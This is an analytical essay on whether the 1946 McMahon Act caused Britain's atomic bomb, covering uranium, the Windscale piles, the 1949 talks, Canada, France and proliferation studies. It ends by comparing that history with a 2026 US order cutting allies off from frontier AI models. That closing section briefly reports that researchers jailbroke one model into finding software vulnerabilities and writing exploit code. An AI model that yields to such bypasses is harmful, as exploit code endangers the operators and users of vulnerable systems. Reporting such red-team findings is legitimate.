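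One conversation exposed a fault that might have ruined both piles. If that conversation had taken place in 1946, the British could have designed the blocks correctly the first time.

Partial access to American work could also mislead the British. Cockcroft learned on a visit to Oak Ridge in Tennessee that uranium oxide particles had turned up near the research reactor there, and he ordered filters for the Windscale chimneys. Builders had already put up the first 70 feet of one chimney, so the filters had to go at the top, along with 200 tons of structural steel. The particles turned out to have come from Oak Ridge's chemical plant.

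British error caused some of the trouble at Windscale. Late in construction, Cockcroft warned that the first pile would need more uranium than expected to sustain a reaction. In August and September 1950 a team trimmed a thin strip from each of a million aluminium cooling fins, because aluminium absorbs neutrons. Americans with several years' experience running piles might have caught the mistake earlier, though they had made serious mistakes of their own.

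### The uranium kept coming

The piles also needed fuel, and an American refusal to share uranium would probably have delayed the bomb more than the refusal to share information did. Britain and the United States, with Canada, had set up the Combined Development Trust in June 1944 to buy up the world's uranium, and by the end of the war it controlled 97 per cent of the supply. An agreement in 1946 divided new ore equally, and on 31 July, the day before Truman signed the McMahon Act, the Combined Policy Committee also conceded that each country would pay only for the ore it received. The change was backdated to the defeat of Japan, so Britain, which badly needed dollars, got a refund for ore that had gone to America.

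The Act did not end this arrangement. According to US State Department minutes of February 1947, Dean Acheson told the committee that the new law did not, for the present, seem to affect the Trust's work. The Atomic Energy Commission would take over the American side of it.

The Act increased the amount of ore in Britain because it barred uranium exports from the United States, which led the Trust to keep a stockpile at Springfields. By the end of 1946 Britain had received 1,350 tons for its own use, and the Trust had stored another 500 at Springfields. A further 1,400 tons arrived in 1947, bringing the total to 3,250 almost three years before the first plutonium pile started up. Brown notes that the American programme was critically short of ore at the time. This imbalance was the main reason the Americans reopened talks in 1947.

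Under the agreement that followed, all the uranium ore mined in the Congo in 1948 and 1949 went to the United States. Britain mostly used the uranium it already had and later drew on the Springfields stockpile. In 1949, under American pressure to use less uranium, it dropped plans for a third pile. That limited how many bombs Britain could make in the 1950s but did not delay the test, because work continued on the two piles already under construction.

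### How long was the delay?

There is no accepted figure for the total delay. The programme ran many years behind the Chiefs of Staff's estimate of 60 British and Canadian bombs a year by 1950, but that was an estimate of what might be possible, and it was four times the output of the plant ministers had approved.

American experience would have helped Britain in three places, and the time saved can be roughly estimated. The first pile had been running for about fifteen months when Windscale sent its first fuel for processing. The fuel had spent about ten of those months in the pile and five cooling. At full power, it would have needed only about seven months in the pile (10 × 0.7), a saving of three. Getting the graphite right the first time might have saved another three to six months. Help in choosing how to cool the piles might have saved between zero and nine months, depending on whether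 it led Britain to Windscale or to Arisaig.

These three figures add up to a delay of six to eighteen months. The first is based on some arithmetic, but the other two are little more than guesses.

Even so, plutonium delivered a year early would have had to wait for the rest of the bomb unless Penney's team had also worked faster. They probably could have, because an earlier delivery date would have strengthened their claim on staff and buildings, and the United States, if it had kept its wartime promises, would have helped with the weapon as well as the piles. If the team had worked faster, Britain might have tested a bomb between spring 1951 and spring 1952.

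Britain would have made this saving only if the United States had kept its promises. If Congress had not passed the McMahon Act, Truman's refusal would still have stood, and the engineers would have faced the same questions about graphite and cooling. The Act by itself probably made almost no difference to the date of the test.

An earlier test would not have given Britain a usable force much sooner. The Ministry of Supply invited firms to tender for the new bombers on 8 January 1947, the day ministers approved the weapon, but the bombers got lower priority than the bomb. When the RAF received its first atomic bombs, it had no aircraft that could carry them, and it had to wait fifteen months for the first Valiant, a delay the cutoff did not cause.

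### A more self-contained programme

The cutoff partly shaped the form of the British programme, but Britain chose much of that form itself. Ministers chose plutonium because it cost less, and they did so while still expecting American help. The scientists estimated that a gaseous diffusion plant would cost about ten times as much as piles for the same number of bombs. American advice could have made either route cheaper, but it probably would not have closed such a large gap.

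Britain could also have built its piles in Canada. Chadwick and Cockcroft suggested this, and the Americans strongly supported it. Canada had plenty of empty land and a laboratory with the right experience. The British government refused because it would have had to borrow more Canadian dollars and the Canadian government would have owned and controlled the piles. Ministers wanted the plants on British soil and under British control, a reason for building at home that did not depend on whether Britain could get help elsewhere.

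The Act had a more direct effect on the choice of coolant. After deciding against water, the engineers preferred helium, but the main source was the United States, and the Act ruled out supplying it for weapons production, so they settled for air. The ban on exporting uranium oxide also cut off supplies to a small uranium works that the chemical firm ICI had built during the war. Hinton built a much larger one at Springfields for £5.5 million, though Portal's staff had begun designing it before the Act became law.

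The diffusion plant at Capenhurst is the best example of duplication. The United States already had such plants and might have supplied Britain with enriched uranium if it had kept its wartime promises, though those promises did not require it to. The British Academy's chronology shows that ministers expected to spend £30 million to £40 million on the plant over five years, but it cost £14 million. The British had done much of the early research on diffusion themselves, and a British firm had made the nickel powder that the Americans used. Even so, an untried process for making the uranium gas failed, and engineers had to redesign that part of the plant at a cost of £250,000. Capenhurst contributed nothing to the 1952 test, but it gave Britain a second source of bomb material two years later.

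Between 1946 and 1953 Hinton's production organisation spent £72 million, Harwell almost £27 million and the weapons establishment just over £9.5 million. The weapon itself accounted for about 9 per cent of the total. Most of the money went on factories and research that repeated, at least in part, what the Americans had already done. American help would have reduced this cost, but Britain would still have had to pay for plants of its own, since Attlee had asked Truman for help in building them.

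The programme's independence also made it vulnerable, because Britain had no large source of plutonium other than the two Windscale piles and the McMahon Act prevented the Americans from supplying any. In May 1952 the second pile grew hot while it was shut down, and in September, weeks before the test, the first did the same and gave off smoke. Investigators concluded that the graphite had suddenly released energy stored during neutron bombardment. Closing the piles would have set the weapons programme back by up to four years. The operators began heating the graphite at intervals to release the energy gradually, and kept both piles running until the first caught fire in October 1957.

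## What Britain did when cooperation was offered again, and what other allies did

The Americans began to ease the cutoff in 1948, when they gave Britain some technical help. They discussed giving it almost everything in 1949, and restored close cooperation in 1958. If Britain was building a bomb only because it had lost American help, each of these steps should have made ministers think about stopping. The Act also shut out Canada and France, but only France went on to build a bomb.

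### The limited exchange of 1948

When the Americans reopened talks at the end of 1947, four of the five aims Arneson lists concerned uranium ore, and the fifth was to tidy up the wartime agreements. On 7 January 1948 the Combined Policy Committee approved an arrangement that diplomats called the modus vivendi. Britain gave up the Quebec Agreement and most of the new uranium. In return, Britain, the United States and Canada agreed to exchange information in nine areas, as far as their laws allowed.

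According to the Department of Energy's *Research*, part of an official history of the American Atomic Energy Commission, the exchange began with extraction chemistry, power reactors, health and safety, and low-power research reactors. It did not cover weapons.

The new arrangement did not slow the British weapons programme. On 19 March Donald Maclean, a British embassy official and secret Soviet agent, told the State Department that Britain was developing atomic weapons, and in May the defence minister told Parliament. Lewis Strauss, one of the five American commissioners, was alarmed when American visitors to Harwell and Risley reported how capable the British were. He was willing to let Britain have atomic bombs but did not want it to make them.

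Other American officials were less surprised. Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state, told colleagues in July that the American side had never assumed Britain would refrain from making weapons, according to the Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the American Members of the Combined Policy* (1948). Vannevar Bush, in *British Plutonium Production*, wrote that nobody at the preparatory meetings "had any idea that the British would refrain" from making plutonium or weapons. He pointed out that the agreed division of uranium was based on a British estimate for two plutonium piles. The Americans who negotiated the exchange therefore expected Britain to accept their information and continue its own program.

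In September 1948 the British asked to add atomic weapons to the exchange. Donald Carpenter, who handled atomic matters for the secretary of defense, had already suggested that Congress might worry less if Britain made its bombs in Canada. F. Neville Woodward, who headed the British scientific mission, answered that many British officers thought Canada was just as vulnerable as Britain. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff were stricter, and would accept a partnership like the wartime one only if Britain kept no atomic plants and no stocks of uranium or bomb material in the home islands.

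By then a minor mistake had nearly wrecked the exchange. The Commission's director of research had authorised Cyril Smith, by letter, to discuss the "basic metallurgy" of plutonium at Harwell during a family trip to Britain. Smith was a metallurgist who had helped to prepare plutonium for weapons. Strauss saw the letter on 12 August. Another commissioner, Sumner Pike, telephoned and cabled Smith and reached him the next day, before he had been to Harwell or told the British anything. But Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, had already complained at the Pentagon that the exchange had grown beyond recognition.

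The exchange of 1948 offered so little of what a bomb-maker needed that it is a weak test of what Britain would have done with full American help. It is more useful as evidence of how long such help would have lasted. The scenario in which the United States kept its promises assumes that British planners could have relied on American information for years. The real exchange was in serious trouble within eight months, over a conversation that had not yet taken place.

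### Eisenhower's suggestion

In February 1949 General Sir William Morgan, head of the British Army staff in Washington, told the British Chiefs of Staff about a conversation with General Dwight Eisenhower, then presiding over the US Joint Chiefs. Eisenhower had "quite clearly proposed" that Britain might give up its atomic energy programme in return for a number of bombs. The British refused. *Bomb offer exposed* (Denison, 1992) reported the record of this meeting, which had been open to the public since 1980 but had drawn no comment. John Kent, the historian who found it, thought the British refused because they were determined to have their own bomb, with or without American approval, and because accepting would have shown that they depended on the United States.

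Eisenhower's suggestion reached London second-hand, and there is no sign that the Cabinet ever considered it. It is therefore much weaker evidence against the causal claim than a formal offer rejected by ministers, which would come close to disproving the claim. John Simpson told Denison that Congress would probably have blocked any such deal. British officers knew enough about Congress to suspect the same, so they may have been refusing an offer they did not expect the Americans to honour.

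Britain would also have had to give up a great deal. Eisenhower seems to have meant the whole atomic energy programme, including the piles and any hope of nuclear power. A government could refuse that and still be willing to let the Americans make its bombs.

### What the Americans proposed in 1949

American officials had meanwhile decided that the 1948 arrangement was not worth keeping. In January 1949, representatives of the State Department, the Defense Department and the Commission met at Princeton, hosted by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Nobody there wanted to try to block the British programme. The group favoured a full exchange, including weapons, provided that the allies put their atomic plants where they made the most strategic sense.

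The policy Truman approved that spring would, as far as practicable, put large plants and weapons factories in the United States and Canada. Britain would store the nuclear parts of bombs only as common war plans required. Britain and Canada together would need no more than 10 per cent of the available uranium over the next five years.

Truman invited leading members of Congress to Blair House in July to hear the plan. Senator Arthur Vandenberg complained that it amounted to bailing out the British again. He asked whether the United States could make all the bombs and earmark some for Britain. Dean Acheson, now secretary of state, dismissed the idea as completely unrealistic, but within five months his department was proposing a similar arrangement.

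In early September, shortly before formal talks began, American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet atomic test. The Soviet bomb made British help more welcome in Washington and weakened the argument that secrecy protected anyone. It also made Britain's need for bombs more urgent.

John Cockcroft put the British plan to the Americans on 24 September. Britain wanted its own complete atomic programme and an exchange with no closed subjects, though the two countries might share a testing ground. The Department of State's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1949) include a British statement that Britain already had the resources and information to make and test atomic weapons. The British may have been bluffing a little, since the first pile was a year from starting up. But they were telling the Americans that help would save Britain time and money, and that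 Britain could manage without it.

In November the Americans sent three officials to inspect the British plants. They reported that the two piles were too far along to sensibly stop, and recommended pressing Britain to cancel a third pile and reduce its gaseous diffusion plant to a pilot plant. When the talks resumed on 28 November, the British still wanted to make weapons in Britain and to have some ready for use under British control.

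Carroll Wilson, the Commission's general manager, gave the American answer on 2 December. Arneson sent London a record of Wilson's remarks in *The American Secretary of the Combined Policy Committee (Arneson) to the British*, warning that they were not formal proposals. Wilson argued that the United States had learned a great deal about weapons since the war and had built a large industry to produce them. He said a few British scientists in the American programme could quickly improve hundreds of bombs, whereas at home they would spend several years building factories. He acknowledged that sending them would "necessarily curtail the weapons effort" in Britain.

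William Penney, whose own project was at stake, thought the American ideas would be logical if the two countries were one. That afternoon he and Cockcroft went to see Wilson, who assured them that no part of the American programme would be closed to British scientists. They warned him that Britain could postpone its weapon plans for some time but would eventually want its own weapons establishment. Wilson did not see this as an insuperable obstacle.

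### What Britain was willing to give up

The British reply reached Acheson on 29 December 1949. It went further to meet the Americans than anything the British had said that autumn.

| Issue | American position | British reply |
|---|---|---|
| Making bombs | In the United States, with some components from Britain if that helped the joint effort | Accept a combined weapons effort for a critical period of three years |
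| Bombs in Britain | A limited number, for use only under common war plans | A limited number, in exchange for British plutonium, with no mention of common war plans |
| Other bombs | Not stored in Britain | Held in Canada at Britain's disposal |
| Plants in Britain | Two piles, a chemical plant and research at Harwell | Two piles and a low-enrichment diffusion plant, with freedom to change the programme within Britain's share of uranium |
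| British weapons work | Free to continue if it did not harm the joint effort | Free to continue in any field if enough staff still went to the United States |

The newspapers described the bargain more simply. *Partnership In Atomic Weapons* (1949), published in New Zealand's Wanganui Chronicle on 14 December, reported that Britain and Canada would give up any idea of making their own bombs if the Americans relaxed their secrecy rules. A Foreign Office minister told the Commons the same day that the talks had not finished (Hansard, 1949), and Britain did not reply for another two weeks. TIME's *Atomic Age Bombs for Britain* was more accurate, reporting that Britain wanted the United States to take over bomb production for at least three years while British research continued.

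Britain was therefore ready to let the Americans make its bombs for a time, but it would not give up the ability to make them later. It kept the piles, insisted on the diffusion plant and reserved its own weapons research. Some American officials suspected that after three years the British would take what they had learned and concentrate on their own bombs, as Penney and Cockcroft had more or less told them.

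This was still a considerable concession. Three years from the reply would have run to the end of 1952, and Britain tested its bomb that October. If the Americans had accepted the terms, Britain would probably have tested its own bomb later than it did, because Penney's best people would have been working in the United States. But it would have had American-made bombs in store well before the RAF received its first British ones in November 1953. The estimate that full American help could have brought the British test forward to 1951 or early 1952 assumes help with no conditions attached, which is not what officials discussed.

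The reply is some evidence for the causal claim. Ministers who had made a British-built bomb an absolute priority in 1947 were prepared, less than three years later, to postpone it in return for access to American bombs. The postponement might have grown from three years to six. A chancellor looking for savings could have asked why Britain needed its own weapons factory when it already had a supply of bombs, and by then the scientists might have settled in America.

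But in December 1949 the British asked for much more than the wartime papers had promised. They wanted finished bombs in Britain and more in Canada at their disposal, and even then they reserved the right to go back to making their own. This request is closer to the scenario in which the United States gave Britain a guarantee than to the one in which it only kept its wartime promises. Nothing in the British reply suggests that shared information alone would have satisfied them.

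### Fuchs

The American commissioners disliked the British reply when they discussed it on 5 January 1950. Strauss noticed that it did not mention common war plans, and another commissioner, Henry Smyth, worried about the three-year limit. David Lilienthal, the chairman, thought officials had spent months haggling over details when they needed a political decision from Truman.

The State Department was more hopeful. Arneson and the department's legal adviser, Adrian Fisher, wrote on 18 January that Britain had come close to the American position on weapons. They thought the two sides could settle bomb storage and the length of the agreement. The main dispute was over Britain's freedom to build more production plants, and even there the Americans were in a weak bargaining position because Britain could cause trouble over uranium.

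On 2 February Strauss interrupted a Commission meeting to report that Klaus Fuchs, who now held a senior post at Harwell, had confessed to espionage. Three of the commissioners had been present the previous November when Wilson drew the Commission's attention to an FBI letter about a British atomic spy case. The talks had continued after that warning, but they stopped after Fuchs's confession became public.

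The Press's *Official U.S. Discussions* (1950) reported that some congressmen predicted new opposition to sharing weapon secrets with Britain and Canada. In April the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. "Atom Envoy" to Revive Talks with Britain* (1950) described an attempt to revive the talks, with Britain still asking for a full share of atomic secrets and an ample stock of bombs. Acheson, whom Brown quotes, recalled that the talks went into "a deep freezer from which they did not emerge in my time".

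The Department of Energy historians think Britain's chances of a partnership were doubtful even without Fuchs, and they are probably right. Any agreement still had to get through Congress, where Vandenberg and Hickenlooper had been hostile all summer. But the Soviet test had improved the mood of the congressional committee by October, and Truman had told an official that he would take the issue to the country if it became a party matter.

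Whether the deal could have passed depended on American politics. Britain had shown what it would accept before anyone in Washington heard of Fuchs's confession, so his arrest does not weaken the British reply as evidence of what Britain wanted.

### The Atlantic alliance, the hydrogen bomb and 1958

Britain also continued its programme after the North Atlantic Treaty of April 1949, which committed the United States to treat an attack on Britain as an attack on itself. Attlee later said the lack of such an alliance was a reason for the 1947 decision. Yet eight months after signing the treaty, his government was still demanding bombs on British soil and the right to make more.

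The treaty was a weaker guarantee than it sounds. American planners did not expect to hold western Europe against a Soviet invasion in 1949, as Kent told Denison, and feared that Britain might fall too. The treaty also gave Britain no say over the American bomb. American bombers had been flying from British bases since the Berlin crisis of 1948, with no explicit agreement on when they could be used. Brown writes that the Americans withheld their plans for an air war from the British. British ministers had begun to worry that the bases would draw a Soviet attack on Britain.

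Attlee flew to Washington in December 1950 to ask about the use of atomic bombs in Korea. The American diplomat Philip Jessup recorded that President Truman gave Attlee an assurance about consulting Britain. When Attlee asked whether they should put it in writing, Truman said that if a man's word was no good, writing it down would not make it any better. The Americans had already disowned an earlier promise to Attlee that Truman had signed.

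So the alliance removed part of the military reason for a British bomb, but the way the Americans ran it gave Britain a new reason, which was to restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union. Churchill's government made this argument for the hydrogen bomb in 1954. The United States had tested a thermonuclear device in November 1952, a month after the first British atomic test, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1953. Churchill told his colleagues that Britain needed the most modern weapons to keep its influence as a world power and help prevent a major war. Brown adds that a British hydrogen bomb seemed the only way to restrain one superpower while deterring the other.

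The Act was still in force when ministers decided to build the hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and Congress relaxed it only modestly the following month. The decision can therefore show how the American guarantee affected British policy, but not how restored cooperation would have. It counts against the causal claim, since Britain had a treaty, American bombers on its airfields and a wartime friend in the White House, and still chose to build a far more powerful weapon.

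Cooperation resumed only in 1958. After the Soviet Union launched its Sputnik satellites in the autumn of 1957, Prime Minister Harold Macmillan persuaded Eisenhower to pool the two countries' work, and the Mutual Defence Agreement of July 1958 let them exchange weapon designs. By then Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs. It continued to make warheads, several based on American designs, and still does. In the 1960s it gave up building long-range ballistic missiles and bought American Polaris missiles for its submarines, but fitted them with British-made warheads.

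Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, a master's thesis based on newly released papers, argues that the agreement completely ended Britain's pursuit of an independent deterrent. If he means that Britain could no longer sustain its force without American help, later history largely supports him. That is good evidence that full access to American knowledge changed the form of Britain's programme, both what it built and how much of it Britain designed alone. But this access did not lead any government to close Aldermaston.

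Britain also had a practical reason to keep making warheads after 1958. Congress had changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs, but only with an ally that had already made "substantial progress" of its own, and Britain was the only one that qualified. Britain had won back American cooperation through its own programme, and a government that shut the programme down might have wondered how long the cooperation would last.

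### Were money and careers already committed?

A defender of the causal claim can accept all of this and still object that the evidence comes from too late in the programme. By 1949 Britain had half-built factories and thousands of people working on the bomb. Governments dislike abandoning projects they have spent large sums on, and engineers, officers and officials whose careers depend on a project will find new reasons for it. On this view, Britain's behaviour after 1949 shows that bomb programmes are hard to stop, but not what ministers would have done in 1946, when they had spent very little.

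Money already spent partly explains why Britain went on with the piles. In late 1949 even the American inspectors thought it too late to stop them, and Britain never offered to. It explains much less about the weapon, which had taken only a small share of the money and was the cheapest part of the programme to abandon. If ministers had merely been protecting their investment, they could have kept the piles running, sold the plutonium to the Americans for finished bombs and let Penney's group go. The Americans were offering almost exactly that, but the British made a deliberate effort to keep a right to resume making weapons.

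British governments could also cancel expensive nuclear projects when an ally offered a substitute. Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile, had cost tens of millions of pounds when Macmillan's government cancelled it as a weapon in 1960 and arranged to buy an American missile instead. When the Americans cancelled that missile too, Britain accepted Polaris. The money already spent did not stop ministers from depending on the United States for missiles, an important part of the force, though they would not depend on it for warheads.

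Later evidence cannot answer one version of the objection, that having a bomb programme may itself have led British ministers to want a bomb. If Britain had relied on American weapons from 1946, its government and later ones might never have come to think a British warhead was essential. Only evidence from before the cutoff, such as the production decision, can settle that. The later episodes add to that evidence, and they count most against the narrower idea that Britain was only ever waiting for the Americans to relent.

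### Canada and France

The McMahon Act of August 1946 excluded Canada as well as Britain. Canada built no bomb, although it had uranium, a share in the wartime project and a large research reactor at Chalk River that started up in 1947 and could make plutonium. At the talks in September 1949, Dean C. J. Mackenzie, who ran Canada's National Research Council, asked for full cooperation in everything except weapons, in which he said his country had no interest.

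Canada's example shows that exclusion alone was not enough to make a capable ally build a bomb, but Canada had decided against one before the Americans shut anyone out. C. D. Howe, the minister responsible, told the Canadian parliament in December 1945 that the country had no intention of making atomic bombs. Attlee's committee approved Britain's plutonium plant the same month. Both governments had chosen their direction while cooperation was still on offer, and they kept to it after the offer lapsed.

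Canada also differed from Britain in ways that mattered more than the Act. Its location gave it a security guarantee, because the United States could hardly have let an enemy attack it, whatever any treaty said. It had no empire to garrison and had not recently been one of the three great powers. The Act probably hurt Canada less, too. The Americans wanted data from Chalk River, and the Canadian ambassador said in 1949 that his country's scientists had gained considerably from the limited exchange.

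France seems to support the usual story, because it was shut out and did build a bomb. French physicists had been among the leaders in the field in 1939, and some of them worked in the wartime laboratory in Montreal. The Quebec Agreement then kept their government out. Holmes notes that Britain had agreed with the physicist Hans von Halban to share nuclear information with France after the war, but dropped the promise when the Americans protested.

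The timing of France's bomb does not fit a simple reaction to the Act. France set up an atomic energy commission in October 1945, before the cutoff, and ran its first reactor in 1948. Ministers did not seriously consider weapons until December 1954, more than eight years after Truman signed the Act, and France tested its first bomb in February 1960. By then France had joined the Atlantic alliance and lost a war in Indochina. The Americans had also refused to support the attack on Egypt in 1956, when the Soviet leader hinted at nuclear retaliation against both France and Britain. Those events gave French governments better reasons to build a bomb than the Act did.

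France is a better guide to what Britain's programme might have become. After Suez, Macmillan repaired relations with Washington and won the 1958 agreement. The Americans did not offer France the same terms, and it developed its own warheads, missiles and submarines at great cost. If Congress had never reopened the exchange of nuclear information, Britain would have had to do the same or accept a smaller and older force. The comparison supports the claim about the programme's form, but only for the later years of the cutoff.

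Neither country's history shows whether Britain would have built a bomb without the cutoff. A test would require an ally with Britain's wealth, fears and ambitions that kept full American help from 1945 onwards, and because of the Act, no such country existed.

### What the statistical studies can add

Political scientists have tried to make up for the small number of cases by comparing every country over many years. Sonali Singh and Christopher Way's *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004) used data on 154 countries from 1945 to 2000 to estimate separately what made a country more likely to explore the idea of a bomb, seriously pursue one and acquire one. States with an established rival or frequent military disputes were more likely to go ahead. States allied with a great power were less likely to, though this finding was less reliable.

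In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found that states with a guarantee of protection from a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons. They also studied South Korea, which gave up a weapons programme in the 1970s under American pressure. If Britain resembled the average country in their data, it would have been less likely to build a bomb with such a guarantee.

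Research on technical help suggests the opposite. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that countries were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons if they had received "sensitive assistance", meaning help with weapon design, supplies of bomb-grade material, or help building plants to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examined more than 2,000 agreements on peaceful nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that even civil help had a similar effect. The risk was greatest where the recipient also faced a military threat.

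Attlee asked Truman for help with plutonium plants, which would count as sensitive assistance under Kroenig's definition. Keeping the wartime promises should therefore have made a British bomb more likely. This literature does not support the idea that denying a country technology drives it to build a bomb it would not otherwise have wanted. Its only support for the claim that the Act led Britain to build a bomb concerns protection, which the Act neither offered nor forbade.

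These averages may not apply to Britain, however. The thousands of yearly observations include only nine countries that had acquired nuclear weapons by 2000. Britain was the third, after the United States, which had nobody to deny it help, and the Soviet Union, which stole some of what it needed. Most of the help that Kroenig studied went to countries such as Israel and Pakistan, which had less nuclear expertise than Britain had in 1946 and could gain more from help. The agreements that Fuhrmann studied begin three years after Britain decided to build a weapon.

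Nobody can compare allies that the Act shut out with allies that it didn't, because it applied to every foreign country from the same date. In 1946 no country had an American nuclear guarantee by treaty either. A statistical model can therefore estimate how a guarantee would have affected Britain only by assuming that Britain in 1946 would have responded as West Germany or South Korea did decades later. Those countries had American troops on their soil and, after 1968, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to consider.

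The results also depend on which start date the researcher uses for the British programme. Singh and Way date Britain's serious pursuit of a bomb from 1947, the year of the weapon decision, while Bleek's own list of dates goes back to the wartime project of the early 1940s. If the programme began in 1947, Britain appears to have started it just after losing American help and before gaining an American guarantee. If it began in the early 1940s, Britain was already pursuing a bomb when the data begin in 1945, so later events cannot explain why it started. Either way, Britain acquired its bomb in 1952, three years after the Atlantic alliance gave it the protection that is supposed to make allies stop.

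## What the case suggests about allies shut out of advanced AI

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, an American AI company, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both were frontier models, among the most capable in existence. The order made no exception for allies, and commentators soon compared it with the atomic secrecy of the 1940s.

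If the McMahon Act drove Britain to build a bomb, we should expect the order to drive allies to build their own frontier models, but if Britain would have built one anyway, we should expect allies mostly to continue with existing plans, perhaps faster or with different suppliers.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic had released the two models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 June. They shared an underlying system, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and was on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for defending computer systems. Anthropic had already let 200 institutions in 15 countries test an earlier version, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

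Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, set out the terms in a letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the company now needed a licence to supply the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

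Lutnick's letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or bypassed its safeguards. The official also said that Anthropic had refused to pause the release and that the model had to stay locked until the government had strengthened its defences.

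Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) identifies the other company as Amazon and the model as Fable. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic answered that several older and weaker models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, and the government has not published its own assessment.

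On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos to selected companies and agencies, all of them American, as Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, eighteen days after imposing them. Fable went back on sale worldwide the next day, while foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for Mythos.

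*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

The legal basis for this power is weak. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet, as Lawfare pointed out. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to some of these uses. By October the administration had still not published its framework for frontier models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it is unclear, among other things, whether companies may share their models with foreign governments at all.

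Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, tests frontier models before release by voluntary agreement with the companies, and it helped test Fable's safeguards. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until American officials had tested them, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*, a Greek summary of a Politico report. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία*. Anthropic did not give the institute its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, but the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

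The September request is closer to the events of early 1946 than the June order is. In both cases, without any new law, American officials withheld help from British specialists who had been working alongside Americans.

### The comparison with nuclear secrecy

In an article that The Straits Times reprinted as *AI has granted America vast new powers*, The Economist compared the order to the end of American help for the British bomb after the war, the attempt to block cryptography exports in the 1970s, and the decision not to export the F-22 fighter. The Economist expected that America would keep the best models for itself, allies would get the next best, and everyone else would get a weakened version.

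The Economist also observed that nuclear cooperation with Britain resumed only after Britain had developed its own technology. It advised allies to build bargaining strength through more energy, easier planning rules and more data centres, rather than complain about the state of the alliance.

The history partly supports that advice. Britain's bomb helped it win back American cooperation, but only after twelve years, and Britain had started with scientists who knew the American design. The Economist itself thought today's allies were nowhere close to rivalling companies like Anthropic.

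It also suspected that officials had wanted Anthropic to switch the models off for everybody, and had named foreigners only as a way to get there. If so, the order resembles the McMahon Act, which also hurt allies in the course of a domestic argument. Anthropic was already in a quarrel with the government. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by Harris and Cho, explains that Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance.

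Other writers compared AI with nuclear weapons more loosely. The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb* (2026) argued that governments become more determined to control access to AI as it grows more powerful. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models with nuclear weapons. Neither comparison depends on what happened to Britain in 1946, so neither helps much in predicting what allies will do.

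### What had governments begun before the order?

A sovereign AI programme is a state-backed effort to have AI models or computing capacity under national control. France, India, Canada, Britain and the European Union had all announced one well before June 2026.

| Government | Programme | Announced | Stated size |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | National AI strategy | March 2018 | €1.5 billion of public money by 2022 |
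| India | IndiaAI Mission | March 2024 | About 104 billion rupees over five years, with at least 10,000 AI chips |
| Canada | Sovereign AI Compute Strategy | December 2024 | Up to C$2 billion |
| Britain | AI Opportunities Action Plan | January 2025 | Twenty times more public computing capacity by 2030, and later up to £500 million for a Sovereign AI Unit |
| European Union | InvestAI | February 2025 | €20 billion towards "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips |

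The figures are promises, and governments often spend less than they promise. They also cover different things, since France's first strategy was largely about research while the European plan is about computing power. But all of these programmes began before the order, so it cannot have caused them to start.

France, India, Canada and Britain had all announced their programmes before Trump took office on 20 January 2025. This timing counts against a reply that a defender of the other view could make, as with the bomb, that the pressure began before the formal act because allies might have seen trouble coming once Trump returned to office. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) traces the confrontation with the European Union to a speech that Vice President JD Vance gave in Paris in February 2025, but the EU launched InvestAI on the same day, far too soon to be a response to the speech.

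Some later announcements look more like reactions. On 16 June, four days after the order, the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, said that France would adopt an AI model based on technology from the French company Mistral AI. He also said that the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, had chosen the French firm ChapsVision to replace the American software company Palantir. *Mythos Export Controls?* (Kim, 2026) reports both decisions as part of the allied response to the order.

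The second decision shows the risk of judging by dates alone. Intelligence services don't usually choose a major software supplier in four days, so this choice was probably well under way before the order. The order also hadn't affected Palantir. Lecornu may have brought the announcement forward, or simply chosen a good week for it. The Mistral decision could be a real response to the order, but the French state had already supported its own AI industry for years.

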